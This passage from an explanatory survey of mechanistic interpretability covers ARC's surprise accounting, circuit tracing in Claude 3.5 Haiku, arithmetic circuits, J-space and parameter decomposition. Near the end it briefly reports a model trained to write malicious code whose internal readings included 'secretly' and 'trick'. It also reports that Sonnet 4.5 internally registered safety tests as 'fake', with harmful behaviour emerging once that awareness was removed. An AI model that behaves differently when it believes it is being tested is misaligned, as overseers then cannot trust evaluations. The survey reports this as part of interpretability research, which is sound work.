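The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to proving that the digits of π have no pattern. Nearly everyone expects a tenth of the digits to be zeros, but nobody can prove it. Similarly, a researcher who finds that one curve detector feeds another normally assumes that no hidden neuron cancels the effect, but a proof would have to rule this out. ARC proposes instead to assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out, and to estimate the network's accuracy on that basis. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, such estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did.

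Without a proof, an explanation needs some other check against being made up to fit. ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck remains once the explanation is known:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the things that happened to work out in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is given the explanation. The sum closely resembles the two-part description length from the first section.

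ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. If each output were a coin toss, this would be a surprise of 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes one bit and lowers the remaining surprise to $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 22 more bits, one for each matching pair of gates or connections, and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true. The total of explanation and remaining surprise has fallen from 256 bits to 23.

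A lower total surprise is better, but people also need to know when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, training that picks out one in a thousand random networks has applied about ten bits of optimisation. Training can't apply more bits of optimisation than there are bits in the weights.

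Full understanding in this sense doesn't require a short explanation. ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. A network that stored a billion bits of random biographies could therefore be fully understood through an account a billion bits long. An explanation that meets the criterion will be compact only if training fixed little information.

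### Networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a challenge to other researchers. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, like the ones Michaud and colleagues turned into programs, and process one number at a time.

ARC requires an explanation of one of these networks to include a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from sampled inputs. Running the network on a few thousand random sequences would also give its accuracy, but would not show the reasons for it. ARC judges an estimate by its total surprise or, less strictly, by whether it is at least as precise as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

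| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Five of 16 neurons decoded |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built version finds it with two neurons. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they hold ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the score for the second position is −2, so the network selects the first position, where the 3 was.

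The trained network works similarly, but its weights are less regular. The difference between its scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two numbers. The positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is always right if the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,000. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and about 22 for the near-equality in the other two. The total, about 40 bits, plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training. ARC also used the small mismatch in the last two regions to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

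This method checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For a long sequence, the list of checks would take far more bits than the weights. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis of the 32-parameter network. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to full understanding.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC decoded five neurons by following the strongest connections. The table describes what each approximately holds (treating the largest number as zero if all are negative), with its value after the network has read 2, 9, 4 and 6:

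| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 3 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-to-last number | 3 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-to-last number | 0 |

Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the example, neuron 1 leaves out the 9, and its value is 0 because the largest remaining number, 6, is also the latest. ARC built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, and the account does not cover 11 of them. Most of those 11 have many connections of similar strength, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The approximations also become less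 accurate for the more complex neurons, and ARC has no estimate of how much accuracy is lost.

Other people have since posted partial results. One closely fitted neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a linear formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference from the smaller ones. The same person found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, and that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Neither person gave the accuracy estimate that ARC asked for.

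### Whether the standards are too strict

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain, which weakens ARC's argument that fully understanding its networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. ARC bases this argument on its network having only 432 parameters and on language models being able to do the same task easily. The modular addition network is more than 500 times as large, yet its formula fits on one line. Its middle layer has 512 neurons, enough for their irregularities to average out, while ARC's network has only 16 neurons for a task that takes 22 in the clear design. A larger network might solve ARC's task in a more orderly way, much as Wolfram's readable arrays of logical operations were larger than the smallest ones.

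The standards also measure more than most people mean by understanding. The formula for modular addition predicts a network's answers very well, yet Yip and colleagues proved only loose bounds on the middle layer's error. That matters mainly to someone who wants a guarantee or, like ARC, wants to estimate failures too rare to show up in sampling. Gross gives another reason for strictness in his interview with Filan. If AI systems are to produce explanations automatically, people need a grading method that is hard to cheat, and a short proof with a strong guarantee is hard to fake.

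If an explanation fails a test, that is only weak evidence that the network has no compact account, since researchers may have missed one. People may also be unable to follow an explanation that passes. ARC is looking for algorithms that produce mechanistic estimates for any network, and it acknowledges that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this.

### Scoring an explanation part by part

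Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a score that counts the difficulty of understanding separately. They describe a network as a diagram of parts and connections, and add up three lengths:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + L(\text{parts}) + L(\text{interpretation})$$

The length of an explanation is the sum of three terms, which cover the diagram, the contents of its parts, and how those contents relate to concepts that a person already has. The user separately decides how much error to allow, and the best explanation is the shortest one within that limit. Each part's explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct the part, which rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function".

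Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies which of two animals and which of two colours is present. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal section and a colour section that share an intermediate step reduces this to 1,824 bits. The colour section doesn't need the shared step, so removing that connection and its eight weights brings the total down to 1,744 bits.

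Splitting a network further makes its parts simpler but its wiring longer to describe, so a diagram with a vast number of trivial parts would score badly. The parts may also become shorter but harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a shorter diagram as an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh the added difficulty of interpreting it. They note that this difficulty depends on the reader, and they give no way to measure it. They suggest using a code that gives shorter lengths to the kinds of parts people tend to find clear, such as those with few connections. The total length then depends on whether that choice is right.

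The example saves 17% on a classifier invented for the purpose, and the proposal has not yet been tested on a trained network. Even with a trained network, someone would have to find the shorter diagram before scoring it, and the score doesn't make the diagram easier to find.

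## Circuits traced in language models

Researchers tracing circuits in large language models usually start from a single prompt instead of a whole task, because few of these models' tasks have a known formula to look for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes it, mainly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

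### Replacing neurons with features

Like the transformer that learned modular addition, language models have attention and MLP layers. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The MLP neurons are hard to interpret, probably because of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. Its units, which serve as the features, far outnumber the MLP neurons, but only a few are active at a time.

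In the version they prefer, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

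JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and an error of about 11.5%.

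Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model's replacement on passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these passages.

The replacement model is easier to read than the original, but it isn't smaller. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 2.6 billion weights. Each feature needs 2,304 numbers just to read the residual stream. That is nearly 5.8 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has weights. An account built from these features can be compact only if a given behaviour depends on very few of them.

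### From one prompt to a graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it and record its attention patterns. They fix these patterns in the replacement model and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but only because of the error terms.

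With attention fixed, the features' effects on one another simply add up. The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose one feature has activation 3 and a connection of 0.4 to $t$, and another has activation 1 and a connection of −0.5. Together they contribute 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and $t$ becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. An attribution graph shows all these effects, with the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs as its nodes.

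Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes the nodes and connections that have the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, to four different sizes. They measured completeness, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph:

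| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A researcher then labels the features by looking at texts that activate them, and groups those that play the same role. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

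Lindsey and colleagues begin with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The grouped graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku's output was "Sacramento". The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to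 changes in the model's answer, which this procedure does not guarantee.

In a broader check of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues also found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version built for one prompt, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for single steps than for long chains.

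### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why attention selected that word. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

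Error terms can also hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why the features for declining were inactive.

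The features may divide up the computation too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model better, but their features tend to be more specific, so a more accurate account lists more features.

A map for all prompts would be much harder to produce. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and many pairs have strong connections that never matter because the two features are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its features occur together filters out many of these irrelevant connections, but it hides cases where one feature consistently keeps another inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the general connections hard to interpret, except when they restricted the map to a narrow task such as addition.

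Later work has spread the method and automated parts of it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for open models. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar two-step circuits for capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *ADAG* also describes features and groups them without human labelling, producing 64 groups for a whole dataset of questions about capitals. This automation does not recover what the error terms and fixed attention patterns leave out.

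### One rule or many for addition

Addition is a good test of whether language models learn a short rule, because the task has one and researchers can try every pair of two-digit numbers. Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses their last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

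In between are features that act like entries in a table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument for why a step like this is necessary. Suppose a feature adds a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number to a contribution $v(b)$ from the second and is active when the total passes a threshold. Then

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

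A feature built in one step from two numbers adds a contribution from each and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined value as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. So a feature for "the sum is 5" can't be built directly from the two numbers in one step.

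Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and left the path for size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a compact account of addition but does not match the circuit they had traced.

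These findings broadly agree with those of Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". On their account, individual neurons respond to patterns such as a sum in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and no single algorithm produces the answer. Ameisen and colleagues add the connections between the heuristics. In the 18-layer model, they mapped 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition, a large number for a task that has 10,000 possible questions and can be described by a one-line rule.

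Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a much shorter account. They studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters and found that the models represent each number by its size and its position on several circles:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

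The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, encodes the last digit. The matrix $C$ maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, the residual stream has 4,096 entries, so $C$ contains about 37,000 numbers. Listing a separate representation for each of the integers from 0 to 99 would take about 410,000 numbers.

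To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and then inserted the helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations. Inserting only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the mapping was just flexible enough to fit anything.

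Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers using the clock method seen in the modular addition networks. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into the answer. 1% of the neurons are enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary because a feature for "ends in 5" and a circle with period 10 represent the same property in different ways. But some of the features they found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description based on periodic waves.

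The main disagreement is over how the models combine the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this step. It might consist of many table-like features, each correct for part of the problem. A single rule could still describe their combined effect, since hundreds of individually crude neurons add up to one integral in the modular addition networks of Yip and colleagues. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, so the formula is well supported as an account of how these models represent numbers, but not of how they add them.

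Different models may also add numbers in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied different networks than Anthropic did, and they say the clock method could be one of several working together. The helix for the sum mattered least in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models.

The rule $a+b$ also describes some models' answers imperfectly. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 questions correctly, which leaves 1,950 exceptions. If each wrong answer is a number from 0 to 198, listing an exception (the question and the wrong answer) takes about 21 bits. The rule and its exceptions therefore need about 41,000 bits, compared with 76,000 for the full table of answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right, and its exceptions take only about 4,200 bits. Patterns in the errors could shorten both lists. On this task, the more accurate model's behaviour has the shorter description, whatever method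 the model uses internally.

### The same parts in different tasks

A short account of a whole model would require its tasks to share mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues found some that do. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's predicted year to 1998.

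Haiku also shares features between languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used similar circuits, with the same features for smallness and for finding an opposite. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the most influential features varied from prompt to prompt.

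### Order in the representations

Other researchers look for rules in how a model represents information, without tracing each circuit. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the fact that simply adding up vectors for words loses their order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. Their proposed formula pairs each word, or filler, with its role in the sentence:

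$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. $W$ rescales the result and $b$ shifts it. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and there are two roles, first and second. The pair CA then becomes [3, 1], and AC becomes [1, 3].

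A formula of this kind saves space because it describes fillers and roles separately. With 1,000 words and five roles, it needs 1,005 vectors, whereas giving each combination its own vector would take 5,000.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the internal representations of small networks and seven language models. When they replaced a network's own representation with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network, its behaviour changed little, if at all. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the role of describing the object, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences, so it does more than store the examples.

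The formula is closed-form, so one equation gives the representation directly, but its vectors and the matrix $W$ contain many fitted numbers. It also doesn't explain how the rest of the network turns the representation into an answer. McCoy and colleagues have therefore found a compact account of an intermediate result on tasks with clear structure, but not yet of the whole computation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a different kind of order. Its researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the effect of small changes over 1,000 prompts:

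$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The right side measures how much a small change in the residual stream $h$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, alters the final layer at position $t'$. Combined with the weights that turn the final layer into words, this gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers typically describe an activation with at most 25 of these directions. The part these directions capture, which the researchers call the J-space component, accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

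The J-space component is a small part of the model's representations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into the J-space component and the rest, and tested each at equal strength. Swapping the J-space component moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

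The same directions appear to carry intermediate results. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the readings changed from "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes share information through a common channel.

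A common channel would make a model's organisation easier to summarise, but one would still need to know what each component does with information from the channel. Most of the model's representations lie outside the J-space. The method also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

### Uses that need a complete account and uses that don't

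Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the partial success of circuit tracing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to what it calls "pragmatic" goals, judging work by whether it helps with a specific problem instead of by how fully it explains a network. Earlier that year, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are probably too complex to explain from their smallest parts upwards. Ameisen and colleagues still regard a full account as the long-term aim of circuit research. They want interpretable parts and connections that stay valid on every input, and acknowledge that their graphs, which each hold for only one prompt, fall short of this. Some researchers now try to split the weights themselves into simpler parts, or train models with few connections from the start, as the next two sections describe.

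Many uses don't require a full account. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, since an intervention can show that a mechanism operates in a particular context even if most of the model remains unexplained. The citation example shows that a researcher can also change a behaviour after finding only one part that controls it. Partial methods can also reveal problems. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the J-space readings included the words "secretly" and "trick". Such a reading gives investigators a reason to look further, even if the method misses other problems.

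Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder. If a graph contains no sign of deception, the mechanism may still be in the error terms, in the attention patterns that the method takes as given, or in features that are inactive on that prompt. Behavioural tests can also miss a behaviour. During safety tests, Sonnet 4.5's J-space readings sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

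How complete an account must be also depends on whether someone wants to show that a behaviour is rare or that it never occurs. If a behaviour does not occur on any of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident, without any explanation of the network, that it occurs on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. But this test gives little evidence about prompts designed to trigger the behaviour. To rule the behaviour out on those prompts too, the researcher needs a limit that holds for every permitted input, like the guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved for very small networks. The account need not explain everything the model does if it limits the effect of whatever it leaves unexplained. Attribution graphs do not provide such a limit, because their error terms have known values only on the prompt being studied.

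## Splitting a whole language model's weights into parts

Attribution graphs show how strongly features affect one another on a prompt, but not how the model's weights produce those effects. The transcoder used to build a graph is a separate network and may compute its output differently from the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

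Parameter decomposition rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single part of the weights holds it. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they consider it needlessly long, so they look for the parts that give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input.

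### Four demands on the parts

The most developed version of the method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split each weight matrix $W$ into parameter subcomponents, each of which is the product of two lists of numbers:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

The list $V_c$ determines what the subcomponent responds to, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the output. If $V_c$ is (3, −1) and $U_c$ is (1, 2), the input (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the subcomponent adds 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a subcomponent of that size takes only 1,536 numbers to write down. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

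Training adjusts these lists while the original weights stay fixed. The loss, the total error that training reduces, has separate terms for each of four requirements.

The parts must add up exactly to the weights. One loss term penalises the squared difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and a remainder matrix holds any difference that is left.

One loss term encourages a decomposition in which the model needs few subcomponents on any input. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means it should be removable. The loss term is the average of $\sum_c |g_c|^p$ over token positions. During training, the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

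It must be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without much effect on the output. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The multiplier is always 1 when the importance is 1, but when the importance is 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. Nobody can try every combination of values, so the method uses two loss terms. One uses random values of $r_c$, and the other uses values that an optimiser chooses to increase the loss most, which Bushnaq and colleagues call adversarial ablation.

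This demand is strict enough that subcomponents count as needed even when their effects cancel. If one adds 1 to a score on some input and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score. The demand also rules out a decomposition that would meet the other demands without explaining anything. Someone could invent a separate part for each training example, built to produce the right output on that example alone, and add a last part to make the total equal the weights. Each input would then need only one part, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. It fails this demand because the parts made for other examples would spoil the output if they were left on.

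Finally, each part must be simple. Writing it as two lists already limits what it can do, but one subcomponent could still serve two unrelated mechanisms that are never in use together. A further loss term therefore penalises subcomponents that are needed often:

$$\text{average over positions of } \sum_c |g_c|^p \log_2(1+n_c)$$

Here $n_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all positions in the batch. In a batch of 1,024 positions, a subcomponent needed on half of them adds 512 × log₂ 513 ≈ 4,609 to the sum before averaging. Two subcomponents, each needed on a quarter of the positions, together add 2 × 256 × log₂ 257 ≈ 4,099, so splitting the original subcomponent into these two makes the sum smaller.

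All this assumes that most of the network's mechanisms are inactive most of the time. If two mechanisms are both active on every token, these losses do little to separate them.

### From toy models to a language model

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025. It requires the parts to add up to the network's weights, only a few to be needed on each input, and each to be simple. They estimated how much each part contributed to the output, kept only the highest-scoring parts, and trained those to reproduce the output. They tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose correct decomposition they already knew. In the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, the method found one part for each stored feature. It also separated functions in networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, including some functions spread over several layers. Every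 part was as large as the network itself, so the method was too computationally demanding for much larger networks.

Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which replaced these large parts with the two-list subcomponents and learned their importance through random ablations. This worked on many toy networks. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could pick supposedly harmless ablations that made the predictions worse than random, so they added the adversarial term and the penalty on frequent use.

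They then decomposed all of a language model's weight matrices except those that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they split. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used. On average, the model needs about 205 of them at each token position, or 2.1% of those used.

The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the network than on how many parts the researchers allow. When the number allowed varied eightfold, the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

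### How closely the parts reproduce the model

The table gives the model's average prediction loss on new text with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder matrices left out. A figure of 10% in the last column means that the reconstruction predicts only as well as the original model did after 10% of its training.

| What is switched on at each position | Loss | Training compute recovered |
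|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is the relevant one for a short account, because that version of the model keeps only the 205 or so subcomponents that the method marks as needed. Its loss is 0.23 higher, so it typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability. The text it writes usually still resembles the original model's. But late training gains are small and take a lot of computing, so a fairly small rise in loss wipes out most of them. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, a recovery of 10% after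 other researchers replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4.

Adversarial ablation, which removes only subcomponents that the method marked as unneeded, does much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence between the ablated model's output probabilities and the original's, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find the most harmful ablation, 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would score at most 10.8, so the longer searches make this model confidently wrong.

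Part of this failure may reflect the test more than the decomposition. Idle mechanisms in superposition each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. But if an optimiser removes all the noise of one sign, the rest can add up, much like the worst-case errors that weakened the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the optimiser use the same ablation on every text in a batch, but they have no fully satisfying way to decide how much robustness to demand. They also think a better decomposition could be considerably more robust than theirs.

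### What individual parts do

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A language model asked to pick out the one text that did not activate a given part did about as well for these subcomponents as for the features of ordinary transcoders, provided importances below 0.1 were ignored.

The method also splits up attention, which the attribution graphs of the previous section take as given. In the model's second layer, several attention heads attend to the most recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents, so it has a two-part description even though it is spread over several heads. Both subcomponents are needed on more than 96% of tokens. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing other subcomponents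 of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect.

Other mechanisms are less precise. One pair of subcomponents links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", as in "it is likely", but often links them to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Another pair does much the same for "there is" and also covers some cases of "it is".

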